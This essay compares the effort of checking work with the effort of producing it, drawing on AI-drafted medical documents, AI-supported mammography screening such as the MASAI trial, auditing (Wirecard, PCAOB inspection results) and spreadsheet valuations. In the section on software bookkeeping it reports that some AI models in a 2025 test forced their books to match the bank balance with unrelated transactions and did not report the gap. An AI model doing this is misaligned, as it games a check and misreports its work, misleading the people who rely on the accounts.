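Missing two-thirds of errors matters most when the errors are dangerous. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, in which about 7 percent of GPT-4's drafts risked severe harm or death if sent unchanged. If doctors caught a quarter to a third of these, about five in 100 drafts would still reach patients with a dangerous error. The true figure could be much lower, because current models are better and doctors may notice dangerous errors more often than minor ones.

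### Summaries of a hospital stay

To write a discharge summary, a doctor has to find out what happened to the patient and then put it into words. A language model can do both, but a doctor who checks its summary fully still has to find out what happened. Suppose reading the record takes 40 minutes and composing the summary takes 15. The ratio of the time for a full check to the time for the whole task is then at least 40/55, or 0.73, however well the model writes. Doctors can skip much of the reading if they looked after the patient throughout, but not if they took over the ward that morning.

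Published time savings for summaries are larger than this example would allow, so people may not have checked thoroughly. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes a study of rehabilitation discharge summaries in which the median time to complete one fell from 23 to 10 minutes. The researchers examined 11 summaries for safety and found that 9 contained at least one error that a therapist needed to check. The 10 minutes covers the whole task, so we can't tell from it how much of the record anyone reread.

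*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* gives some evidence that errors survive editing. Junior doctors edited hospital summaries written by doctors and by a language model to meet the same standard. They made over 20 percent fewer edits to the model's summaries, although these were 25 percent longer. Senior doctors then rated the edited summaries as equally good overall, but found slightly more false or confused statements in the model's. They blamed many of these statements on awkward wording and on events in the wrong order. To check the order of events, a doctor has to compare several entries in the record, rather than the single entry needed to check a lab result.

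Emergency visits are shorter, and the doctor who treated the patient can often check the summary from memory. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 drafts that found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six doctors each edited that draft, and all but the least experienced removed the false procedures. One invention and six doctors are too few to reveal much about the effect of experience, but the result shows that a reviewer can leave in even a procedure that never took place.

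The omissions in that audit were less worrying. Many were probably unimportant, because 58 percent of the notes the same doctors had written by hand left out the same items. Counting every missing item as an error would make the drafts look worse than the doctors considered them.

If errors cluster in particular parts of a summary, doctors could concentrate on those parts. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found signs of this in summaries of 100 emergency visits, where different types of error tended to appear in different sections. But a doctor who reads only the riskiest sections will miss any errors in the others.

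### When good drafts save no time

Doctors may feel obliged to check everything even when nearly every draft is good. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that uses medication lists, readings from home devices and conversations with patients to draft reports on how well people with long-term conditions are following their treatment. Three doctors reviewed 24 reports and gave them an average score of 4.86 across 12 qualities, on a scale of 1 to 10 where 5 represented their usual work. They changed an estimated 8.3 percent of the content and found one minor safety concern and no serious ones.

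The doctors saw no saving in time, however. Their average score for time and effort saved was 4.79, which was not statistically different from 5, the score that represented writing a report by hand. Writing one by hand typically takes 15 minutes or more. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to an "accountability paradox" in which doctors check the whole report, even when the draft is accurate, because they remain responsible for it.

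This explanation is plausible, but the study is weak evidence for it. The study used doctors' own ratings of the time they saved instead of logging it, and the three doctors' average scores differed (4.00, 5.00 and 5.38). More than half of the cases were urgent, and doctors would probably check those more carefully. If the ratings are accurate, checking and editing together took about as long as writing the report. A more accurate model would not help much, because the doctors were already changing very little.

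### Linking each sentence to its source

A tool can reduce the searching by showing the checker where each statement came from. The system Zhang and colleagues tested does a version of this by placing charts of the patient's readings beside the sentences that describe them. The doctors gave it 5.08 for how efficiently they could find information, barely above the score for their usual method. The study did not include a version without the charts, so it did not test whether the charts shortened the check.

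Links from the draft to its source should help most with false statements. A doctor who clicks on "500 mg" and sees the words "up to two tablets" can correct the dose in seconds. But if the draft omits a penicillin allergy, it has no sentence about the allergy to link. To expose the omission, a tool has to list the facts in the source and show which are missing from the draft.

Fox and colleagues built two checkers that work this way. One used a single request to a language model and flagged 37 percent of notes with a planted omission and 6 percent of notes without one. The other checked each fact separately and flagged 25 percent of the flawed notes and 3 percent of the rest. It also identified the missing fact and rated how serious the omission was. A doctor can confirm a flag like "penicillin allergy not recorded" almost at once. But with either checker, a doctor who read only the flags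 would miss more than 60 percent of the flawed notes.

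## Giving medical images a second reading

Most screening mammograms (breast X-rays) show no cancer. To confirm that one is normal, a second radiologist has to search the whole image again, so the check is a reperformance with a checking ratio of about 1. Checking a finding that is already marked takes much less searching. In an example from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), software circled a small mass with spiky edges, so a radiologist could judge it without having to look for it. Further tests found a 5 mm cancer.

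A radiologist needs to check an AI-drafted scan report for both errors and omissions. They can confirm "8 mm nodule in the upper right lung" by looking at that part of the scan, but can confirm "no other abnormality" only by searching the rest. A radiologist who searches the whole scan before signing has done most of the work of producing the report, so the draft saves little more than dictation time. One who looks only at the places the draft mentions will finish sooner but cannot find anything the AI overlooked elsewhere.

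### What the second reader adds and costs

European breast screening programmes normally use double reading, in which two trained readers each examine every mammogram. The reading is blinded if the second reader does not know the first one's opinion. When the two disagree, some programmes call the woman back for more tests. Others ask a third reader to decide, which is known as arbitration, or have two readers discuss the case until they reach a consensus.

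The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) put the average time to read and report a mammogram at 33 to 48 seconds. They estimated that double reading with consensus or arbitration finds 37 more cancers per 100,000 mammograms than single reading, and causes 443 more false alarms. At those speeds, 100,000 second readings take about 920 to 1,330 hours, or 25 to 36 hours for each additional cancer. This leaves out the time spent settling disagreements and testing the women called back. The Commission's experts recommended double reading but split 10 to 9 on whether its benefits were small or moderate.

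The gain from second readers was larger in a Dutch programme. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 mammograms for two years. The first readers called back 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers called back another 612 and found 82 more cancers, an increase of 13 percent. The programme had no arbitration and called back every woman whose mammogram either reader found suspicious, which helps to explain both the larger gain and the 530 extra false alarms. The study may also overstate the gain, because first readers may search less carefully when they know a colleague will look at the same image.

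Posso, Carles and colleagues (2016), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, calculated the cost of a second reading at a Barcelona hospital. Across 28,636 mammograms, double reading found 148 cancers and single reading would have found 137. Double reading cost €183,523 more, about €6.40 per woman or €16,684 per additional cancer. That is twice the average cost of finding a cancer with one reader, and the researchers concluded that double reading did not appear cost-effective. But they counted only the cancers found, not the treatment or deaths that finding them early might avoid. About half of the additional cancers, though, were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Some of these cancers never cause harm, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment.

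The benefit also depends on who does the second reading. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a study of eight Dutch radiologists, two breast specialists found 25 of the 37 cancers that only a second reader detected. The study also shows that settling disagreements can introduce errors. In one woman's case, the first reader was suspicious, but she was cleared in the consensus discussion and then diagnosed with cancer before her next screening.

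Two readers together still miss many cancers. Coolen and colleagues traced 162 *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. The programme had therefore found 81 percent of known cancers, a share called its sensitivity.

### MASAI: choosing which images get two readings

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could pick out the images that need a second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

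For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas. The radiologists were told to read each image unaided before switching on the marks. The program flagged about the top 1 percent of images as extra high risk, and radiologists were to call back the women in these images unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Hernström and colleagues report the results for the 105,915 women in the analysis:

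| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |

The AI group needed 44 percent fewer readings, and screening found 29 percent more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms. The saving came from leaving out second readings rather than speeding up each reading. Only 3,800 images scored 10, so about 49,000 women had one reader instead of two. The researchers did not time the radiologists, but an earlier report on the trial, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, assumed 50 readings an hour. At that speed, reading the AI group's images would have taken about 970 fewer hours.

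Lång and colleagues also reported where the cancers were among the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group. The last column of this table applies their assumed reading speed:

| Risk score | Mammograms | Readings of each | Cancers found | Reading time per cancer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 102 hours |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 4 hours |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 33 minutes |

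A second reading of the low-scoring images would probably have found very few additional cancers. If it had added 13 percent to the cancers found, as in the Dutch programme, 609 more hours of reading would have found about one more. This estimate assumes that the first readers missed the same share of cancers in low-scoring images as in others, which cannot be confirmed from the number of cancers found at screening.

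The trial also cannot show how much each part of the system contributed, because the radiologists had risk scores, marks on suspicious areas and a rule for second readings all at once. The marks may explain most of the additional cancers found, in which case two readers with marks might have found even more.

The comparison group had a fairly weak form of double reading, because the second reader could see the first one's assessment. Coolen and colleagues cite an earlier Dutch comparison in which blinded double reading found more cancers than unblinded reading but also produced more false alarms. MASAI does not show whether AI-supported reading would beat a blinded programme. All its readings took place at one Swedish centre with mostly experienced radiologists, so the results may differ elsewhere.

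### Cancers that appeared between screenings

The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, because readers can find more cancers at screening without missing fewer dangerous ones. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading, or about 82 cancers compared with 93. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, and it did, but the confidence interval is too wide to show that AI support reduced interval cancers.

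The rise in sensitivity from 73.8 to 80.5 percent is weaker evidence of benefit than it sounds. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even harmless ones. If AI support had found its 76 additional cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have been 338 / (338 + 93), or 78 percent. About two-thirds of the improvement is therefore no evidence that women were better off.

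Many of the additional cancers probably did matter. Hernström and colleagues found that 53 of the 76 were invasive, meaning that they had spread into the surrounding tissue, and the AI group had no more low-grade ductal cancers in situ than the other group. Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer invasive interval cancers with AI support (75 compared with 89) and fewer larger than 20 mm (38 compared with 48), though these differences could be due to chance. Later screening rounds should help settle the question. If the program helped radiologists find dangerous cancers early, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group in those rounds. If they don't, some of the 76 might never have caused harm.

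### When the software is wrong

Readers who can see a risk score may rely on it too much. Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists, because they expected a low score to prevent false alarms and a high score to make radiologists search harder. Their main evidence against harmful over-reliance is that false alarms did not increase. The radiologists also often overruled the program. Hernström and colleagues report that the radiologists called back only 38.9 percent of the women whose images it had flagged as extra high risk, despite the instruction to call back nearly all.

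This is good evidence about one kind of error. When a score is wrongly high, two radiologists read the image and can dismiss the marked area after examining it. A wrongly low score is more harmful because only one radiologist reads the image, with a score indicating that cancer is unlikely. Images scored 1 to 7 also have no marks to examine. Interval cancers did not increase overall, so such errors cannot have outweighed the program's benefits, but they could still be common for particular types of cancer. Screening found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, in the AI group and 40 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite a retrospective study that did not find lower AI scores for these cancers.

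Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could over-trust the program more if they come to regard it as safe. The MASAI radiologists had used it for less than two years, and most did not learn the first results until all the women had enrolled. A radiologist who has seen thousands of low scores without a known miss may search the next image less carefully.

### How long it takes to learn the truth

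When a laboratory technician dilutes a blood sample tenfold and measures 14 units, a colleague can confirm in seconds that the result to report is 140. A radiologist's reading of a mammogram has no equally quick and conclusive check. If the radiologist calls it suspicious, the woman has more tests, and a biopsy (a tissue sample that a pathologist examines) can show whether she has cancer. If the radiologist calls it normal, nobody takes a biopsy, and a mistake is discovered only if a cancer appears later. In the MASAI trial, about 98 percent of women in each group received a normal reading.

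The interval cancer results came out in January 2026, about three years after the last woman in the trial had her mammogram in December 2022. The delay covered two years of follow-up and further time for registration and analysis. The trial also needed about 100,000 women, because interval cancers are so rare. A small sample is almost useless, as it is for rare documents in a lawsuit. Among 1,000 randomly chosen women with normal results, only one or two would later have an interval cancer.

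Even then, an interval cancer does not prove that the reader made a mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In 82 cases, or 69 percent, they saw no sign of cancer even in retrospect. The tumour may have been invisible on the X-ray or may have started to grow later. The other 37 were possible misses, though this count may overstate the errors, since a faint shadow looks more suspicious once the radiologist knows that the woman had cancer.

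The delay also makes it easy to overrate new software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested two versions of a program on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 percent for the older one. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed or could not see at screening, the figures were 44.5 and 45.0 percent. A developer who tested only on cancers found at screening would see a clear improvement and not learn that the newer version was no better at picking out the others.

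Known outcomes can make later checks much faster. Lång and colleagues planned to store the MASAI mammograms so that researchers could run updated programs on them and compare the results with what happened to the women. Like Wei's answer keys, such a collection takes years to prepare, but researchers can then use it to check any number of programs. It shows how often a program is right overall, but not whether today's reading of a particular woman's mammogram is correct.

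A different test can sometimes reveal a missed cancer sooner. UA.News' *Sweden* described a trial at Karolinska University Hospital in which software examined 59,810 normal mammograms and classed 7.6 percent of the women as at high risk of a missed cancer. Researchers randomly offered some of these women an MRI scan. Over 27 months, late detection fell from 26 to 5 per 1,000 women. The late cases included interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 mm and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. On these figures, offering the scan to about 48 high-risk women prevents one late detection. An MRI scan takes far more resources than rereading the X-ray, but it can show tumours that no reader could have found on the X-ray.

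### What health services have decided

Health authorities have drawn different conclusions from the evidence. As of July 2026, the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* recommended adding AI to double reading but advised against single reading with AI support. The Commission rated the certainty of the evidence for both recommendations as very low. Following this advice might catch more cancers, but it would not reduce the number of second readings.

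Non-binding guidelines from ten Italian scientific societies are closer to MASAI's approach. They call for using AI to decide which mammograms get one reading and which get two, but advise against replacing the second radiologist with AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI*.

Researchers in Aberdeen tested an AI program called Mia both as a replacement for one of the two human readers and as an extra reader to catch missed cancers. Rigley reported in *AI spots breast cancer too small for doctors to see* that routine screening of 10,889 women found 106 cancers and AI helped to find another 11. The researchers estimated that AI could cut staff workload by up to 31 percent. The UK National Screening Committee did not recommend AI for breast screening at the time.

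A far larger British trial, called Edith, has started inviting women. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, it will include nearly 700,000 women over three years and test whether most images need only one specialist. In LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*, the president of the Royal College of Radiologists warned that the trial would not quickly fix the shortage of radiologists. Britain screens women every three years, so researchers cannot fully count interval cancers until about three years after the last woman joins.

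### Who can do the check

A reader needs training in mammography but does not have to be a radiologist. ScienceBlog's *AI performs comparably to human readers of mammograms* described a test of 552 readers from the British screening programme, including 206 radiographers (who take X-rays) and 31 breast clinicians. They read 120 difficult mammograms with known outcomes. On average, they detected 90 percent of the cancers and correctly cleared 76 percent of the cases without cancer, about the same as the AI program tested. These averages combine all the readers, so they do not show whether the radiographers did as well as the radiologists.

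The Dutch programme used a less demanding check. The staff who took the mammograms noted whether they would have called the woman back. Where these staff had found a case suspicious but both readers had cleared it, a supervising radiologist looked again. Reviewing only those cases took far less work than reading all 99,013 mammograms a third time. Coolen and colleagues report that the check led the programme to call back 22 more women, six of whom had cancer.

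A woman's symptoms can sometimes justify more tests even when her image looks unremarkable. In MASAI, 169 of the 1,110 women called back in the AI group had reported symptoms such as a lump. But a woman without symptoms has no comparable way to check a normal result, and screening is meant to find cancers before they cause symptoms.

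## Auditing company accounts

Auditors start from the accounts a company has prepared, because they cannot redo a whole year of its bookkeeping, and give an opinion on whether the accounts present its finances fairly. Investors and lenders rely on that opinion, and companies can afford it only because checking accounts takes much less work than producing them.

Nobody seems to have measured how much less work it takes to audit a company's accounts than to prepare them. Listed companies in the United States publish what they pay their auditors but not what they spend on preparing the accounts. Even if they published both figures, the ratio would be hard to interpret, because companies also need their records to pay suppliers and collect debts. We can compare the effort of preparing and checking single items in the accounts, though, and the difference varies greatly.

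### Seven ways to check a figure

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, describes seven procedures. It gives no figures for the effort each one takes, so the effort shown here is a rough judgement based on what each involves.

| Procedure | Example | Effort | What it can miss |
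| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection | Reading the contract behind a sale, or looking at a machine | Minutes per item | A forged contract, or a machine that belongs to someone else |
| Observation | Watching staff count the stock | As long as the auditor watches | Careless counting when no auditor is there |
| Inquiry | Asking a manager why returns rose | Minutes | A false or mistaken answer |
| Confirmation | Asking a bank to report a balance directly to the auditor | One request and a wait for the reply | An account at a bank the auditor has not heard of |
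| Recalculation | Adding up the invoices again | Seconds with software | Wrong figures on the invoices |
| Reperformance | Matching the ledger to the bank statement again | About as much as the original work | Errors in the records that both people used |
| Analytical procedures | Comparing a hotel's revenue with its rooms, prices and occupancy | An hour or two | Errors too small to disturb the pattern |

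Auditors combine these procedures because an easy one often proves little. Asking the company's staff alone is never enough to support a conclusion about an important figure. The PCAOB treats evidence as more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, when the auditor obtains it directly, and when it is an original rather than a copy. Collecting more evidence of the same poor kind does not make up for its quality, so twenty screenshots of a bank balance are no better than one if the same person could have faked them all.

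The errors an audit test can find also depend on which records the auditor starts from. An auditor who picks sales from the ledger and looks for the matching delivery records can find sales that never happened. To find sales missing from the ledger, the auditor has to start from the delivery records. Looking for omissions need not take more work than looking for false entries if the auditor has a separate, complete list to start from. No such list exists for a debt that the managers have kept out of every record.

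### Cash, invoices and loans

A company that sells farm machinery might report $12 million in the bank, $30 million that customers owe on 4,000 invoices, and $200 million in loans to farmers, less $6 million that it expects them not to repay.

To check a company's cash balance, the auditor writes to its bank, using contact details that did not come from the company, and asks for the balance on the last day of the year. If the bank's figure differs from the company's, the company has to explain the difference, perhaps with payments that had not yet cleared. The check may take an hour of the auditor's time, even if thousands of payments went through the account.

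The invoices take longer to check. The auditor might compare each one with the order, the delivery record and any later payment by the customer. At ten minutes per invoice, all 4,000 would take about 670 hours. Suppose the 50 largest invoices add up to $18 million. The auditor could check all of those and a random 100 of the rest in 25 hours. The auditor can estimate the errors in the remaining $12 million only from the random 100, because the other 50 were chosen for their size. The precision of that estimate depends on the same arithmetic as in document review.

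Auditors sometimes choose the wrong sample size. In one audit that the regulator reviewed for the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), some of the samples Deloitte used to test a business unit's revenue were too small to provide enough evidence.

The $6 million is a forecast. The company expects 5 percent of its $200 million in loans to default and expects to lose 60 percent of the money on those ($200 million × 0.05 × 0.60). The auditor can recalculate this in seconds and check the loan balances against the contracts, much as with the invoices, but no document contains next year's default rate. If it turns out to be 8 percent, the loss will be $9.6 million, and a company that reported a profit of $10 million will have overstated it by $3.6 million.

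### Three ways to audit an estimate

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2501*, auditors can test an estimate in three ways, alone or in combination.

Auditors can test how the company arrived at its estimate. For the loans, this means checking the data, the formula and the reasons for expecting 5 percent to default. If 4 percent defaulted in a typical past year and crop prices have since fallen, 5 percent may be reasonable. Checking the estimate takes less work than building it, because the company has already gathered the data and chosen a method.

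Seeing the company's answer first can influence the auditor. PCAOB staff warn in *Audit Focus* that auditors may anchor on management's figure and give too much weight to evidence that supports it. An auditor who has just read five pages of reasons for a figure of 5 percent is likely to find it reasonable, but might have found 7 percent reasonable too.

Auditors can instead develop their own estimate and compare it with the company's. This is reperformance, and the checking ratio approaches 1 if the auditor uses separate data, methods and assumptions. Auditors may borrow some of these from the company, which saves work but carries over any mistakes in them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, has noted that auditors need a reasonable basis for their own assumptions too.

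Redoing the estimate does not show whether the company's figure is right either. An auditor who expects 6 percent of the loans to default and 65 percent of the money on them to be lost would estimate losses of $7.8 million. This differs from the company's estimate by $1.8 million, or 18 percent of its profit, but both sets of assumptions may be defensible. The auditor has to judge how far apart two careful estimates could reasonably be.

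The remaining option is to look at what happened after the date of the accounts. If a farmer who owed $500,000 repays it in February, the auditor knows that the loan was good. This evidence takes minutes to check and is better than any model, but most of the loans run for years and the auditor has to sign within a few months, usually long before it is clear whether the borrower will repay.

### Wirecard

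The most expensive audit failure of recent years involved a bank balance, the easiest of the three figures to check. Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to hold large sums in escrow accounts in Asia managed by trustees. EY, one of the four largest audit firms, approved Wirecard's financial statements for about a decade.

The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that EY, in its audits of Wirecard for 2016 to 2018, had not directly asked OCBC, a bank in Singapore, to confirm that it held the company's money. EY had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. American standards did not govern these audits, but this evidence was weak under the PCAOB's ranking because the auditor had only copies, which came through the company and a trustee it had chosen. If EY had asked OCBC whether the accounts existed and what was in them, a truthful reply would have exposed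 the missing money years earlier.

By the audit of its 2019 accounts, Wirecard said the money had moved to two banks in the Philippines. Both banks said Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents showing its accounts were false. EY refused to approve the accounts because it could not confirm €1.9 billion, about a quarter of what Wirecard claimed to own. The company then admitted the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency on 25 June 2020.

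EY called it an elaborate fraud in which people in several countries set out to deceive the auditor, and argued that even a very thorough audit might not uncover such a scheme. This defence has some force, because the Philippine banks linked false certificates to their own junior employees, so a letter that really came from a bank branch could still have been untrue. A confirmation works only if the request reaches someone at the bank whom the company has not corrupted. A proper check might therefore have failed in 2020, but this doesn't explain why EY accepted the trustee's papers in earlier years.

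Later inquiries criticized the audits. KPMG, which Wirecard's supervisory board had hired to investigate, reported in April 2020 that it could not obtain enough evidence that the money or much of the related business was real. A special investigator for the German parliament concluded that EY had missed signs of fraud and relied on executives' assurances. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator found that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

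### What PCAOB inspectors found

Each year, inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) choose some audits, read parts of the auditors' files, and report the cases in which the auditor signed off without enough evidence. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) estimates that this happened in 39 percent of the audits reviewed across all inspected firms in 2024, down from 46 percent in 2023.

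Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the latest deficiency rates for the six largest American firms. The rates for 2025 were 5 percent at both Deloitte and EY, 9 percent at PwC, 13 percent at KPMG, 33 percent at Grant Thornton and 34 percent at BDO. Across the six firms, inspectors found deficiencies in 39 of the 312 audits they reviewed, or 12.5 percent, compared with 26 percent a year earlier.

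These error rates don't represent typical audits, because inspectors mostly pick audits and topics that they consider risky (PCAOB, *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP*, 2026). In 2025, 36 of the 234 audits they picked for risk at the six firms were deficient (15 percent), compared with at most three of the 59 they picked at random.

If estimates are so much harder to check than other figures, the areas that depend on them should have more failures. The firm reports give figures by area:

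| Area | Deficient audits, 2024 | Deficient audits, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 36 of 220 (16%) | 16 of 227 (7%) |
| Inventory | 12 of 77 (16%) | 4 of 91 (4%) |
| Business combinations | 7 of 53 (13%) | 4 of 54 (7%) |
| Goodwill and intangible assets (five firms) | 8 of 58 (14%) | 2 of 60 (3%) |
| Allowances for credit losses (three firms) | 8 of 19 (42%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |

The last three areas depend heavily on estimates, such as the value of a company the client has just bought. In 2024, allowances for credit losses, which include loan-loss estimates like the $6 million above, did far worse than any other area, but the difference had almost disappeared in 2025. The 2024 figures for allowances cover only Deloitte, KPMG (PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP*, 2026) and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP*, 2026). Those firms' reports list the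 area because inspectors often found problems there, so firms that did better are missing from the count. Some of the failures also concerned the company's internal controls over the estimate rather than the estimate itself.

The types of failure also suggest that estimates are a persistent problem but not an unusually common one. In 2025, auditors at the six firms did not sufficiently test an estimate in 13 of the 39 deficient audits. In at least 12, they did not sufficiently test the data or reports they relied on. Both problems were most common at the smaller firms. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection BDO USA, P.C* (2026) records five audits with each problem, and its *2025 Inspection Grant Thornton LLP* (2026) records four with the first and five with the second. Auditors therefore failed to test estimates about as often as they failed to establish that a list of transactions was accurate and complete,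 which is usually a more straightforward check. The comparison is imperfect because revenue and inventory contain estimates too, and because an inspector can more easily prove that a test is missing than that a judgement was poor.

A company's accounts can be correct even if the audit was deficient. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, published by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, notes that only one of the 312 reviews in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. This is only partly reassuring, because inspectors see the auditor's files and the company's public statements but not its books, so they often cannot tell whether a figure is wrong. At Wirecard, they would have found that bank confirmations were missing, but they would not have discovered that the money was missing too.

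The deficiency rate for the four largest firms fell from 20 percent in 2024 to 8 percent in 2025, but it is disputed whether audits improved. CFO Dive reported that EY attributes its own drop from 28 to 5 percent partly to investment in technology. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) argues that the inspectors' findings may have become more lenient, though it concedes that this is speculation. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14 to 17 percent. Firms can challenge draft findings in private, so outsiders cannot see whether the board removed any. Such a large fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but the published figures don't show whether audits improved or inspections became more lenient.

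### When software does the bookkeeping or the tests

Software can compare all 4,000 invoices with their orders and delivery records, so the machinery company's auditor no longer needs a sample. The PCAOB accepts testing every item where auditors can automate the test effectively. But if all the files come from the company, the comparison shows only that they match, and someone who invents a sale can also invent the order and delivery record.

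The PCAOB (2024) changed its rules with such analysis in mind. When a company gives auditors electronic information it received from outside, such as a customer's order, the auditors now have to find out where it came from and how the company handled it. They also have to test whether the company altered it, or test the controls that should prevent this. Asking the customer directly still provides better evidence than these checks.

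People also have to act on what the software finds. PCAOB staff describe auditors who used software to see whether revenue moved in line with related figures. Some noticed that the analysis included data unrelated to revenue but did not consider how this affected their test.

Evidence on AI agents that keep the books themselves is still limited. In 2025, the accounting software company Penrose had several models do a real business's monthly bookkeeping over a year of transactions. The best models were close to a human accountant's figures in the first months, but their mistakes accumulated. When their books did not match the bank balance, some used unrelated transactions to close the gap instead of reporting it. Models have improved a lot since then, so the error rates are probably out of date, but the test still shows a weakness in matching the books to the bank. This common check is quick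 and normally catches honest mistakes, but it fails if the bookkeeper, human or software, adjusts the entries until they match.

Regulators have mostly left responsibility for AI output with the people who use it. In 2024, audit firms told staff at the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, that they expected the same supervision and review for work done with generative AI as for any other work. Britain's Financial Reporting Council reported in 2025 that the country's largest audit firms were not formally measuring how their automated tools affected audit quality. Without such measurements, a firm cannot know how many of a tool's errors its reviewers catch.

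## Checking spreadsheets, valuations and forecasts

The farm machinery company's $6 million loss estimate is a small *financial model*, a calculation that combines past figures with assumptions about the future. Analysts build much larger models in spreadsheets to decide what a company is worth or whether it can repay a loan. A checker can compare a copied figure with its source in a minute, but may need days to judge an assumption and years to find out whether the forecast was right.

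### The layers of a small valuation

A discounted cash flow valuation estimates what a company is worth from the cash it will generate. Future cash is worth less than cash today because the owner has to wait for it and may never receive it. Suppose a company generated $9.8 million last year, and an analyst expects this to grow by 5 percent a year for five years and by 3 percent a year after that. The analyst uses a discount rate of 9 percent, which means dividing each future amount by 1.09 for every year of waiting. The first five years of cash are then worth $43.9 million today.

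In year five, the company generates $12.5 million. All the cash after that is worth 12.5 × 1.03 / (0.09 − 0.03), or about $215 million, at the end of year five, and $139.5 million today. The total value is $183.4 million.

The table splits the check into layers. The effort is a rough judgement for a model of this size, and the last column shows how much one mistake or different choice would change the value.

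| Layer | How to check it | Effort | Example | Change in value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copied figures | Compare $9.8 million with the annual report | A minute | Someone typed 8.9 | −9% |
| Formulas | Read each one and recalculate it | Minutes | The sum leaves out year five | −4% |
| Structure | Work out whether the steps fit together and whether any are missing | An hour or more | The later cash is discounted for six years instead of five | −6% |
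| Assumptions | Compare them with the company's history, its rivals and the market | Hours or days | Long-term growth is 4 percent instead of 3 | +16% |
| Forecast | Compare it with the cash the company really generates | Years | A rival takes half the customers | Unknown in advance |

A typing error can change a valuation more than an extra percentage point of long-term growth, but it is easier to catch. Entering $98 million instead of $9.8 million would multiply the value by ten, and anyone who knows the company would notice. Long-term growth of 4 percent looks as reasonable as 3 percent, and no document shows which is right. That choice affects the three-quarters of the value that comes from cash generated after year five.

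Omissions belong mostly to the structure layer. If the company owes its pension fund $30 million and the spreadsheet leaves out that debt, the owners' share will be $30 million too high even if every cell is correct.

As with the loan-loss estimate, redoing a valuation does not show whether its assumptions are right. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, compared spreadsheets that different professional analysts had built for the same companies. The analysts' figures for the risk-free interest rate, which they can largely look up, matched within the set tolerance in 66 percent of comparisons. Their discount rates were within half a percentage point of each other in only 13 percent. The median gap was 1.47 points, and adding that to the discount rate in the example would cut the value by 20 percent, to $147 million. In 14 comparisons of share prices based on the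 same year's accounts, the two prices were never within 10 percent of each other.

### How many errors inspectors find

Even a spreadsheet's formulas are harder to check than they look. In a 1999 experiment described in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), Raymond Panko had students search a spreadsheet for errors individually, then pool their results in groups of three. Individuals found 63 percent of the errors on average, and groups found 83 percent. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) reports similar results for individuals in other laboratory studies, ranging from 50 to 80 percent.

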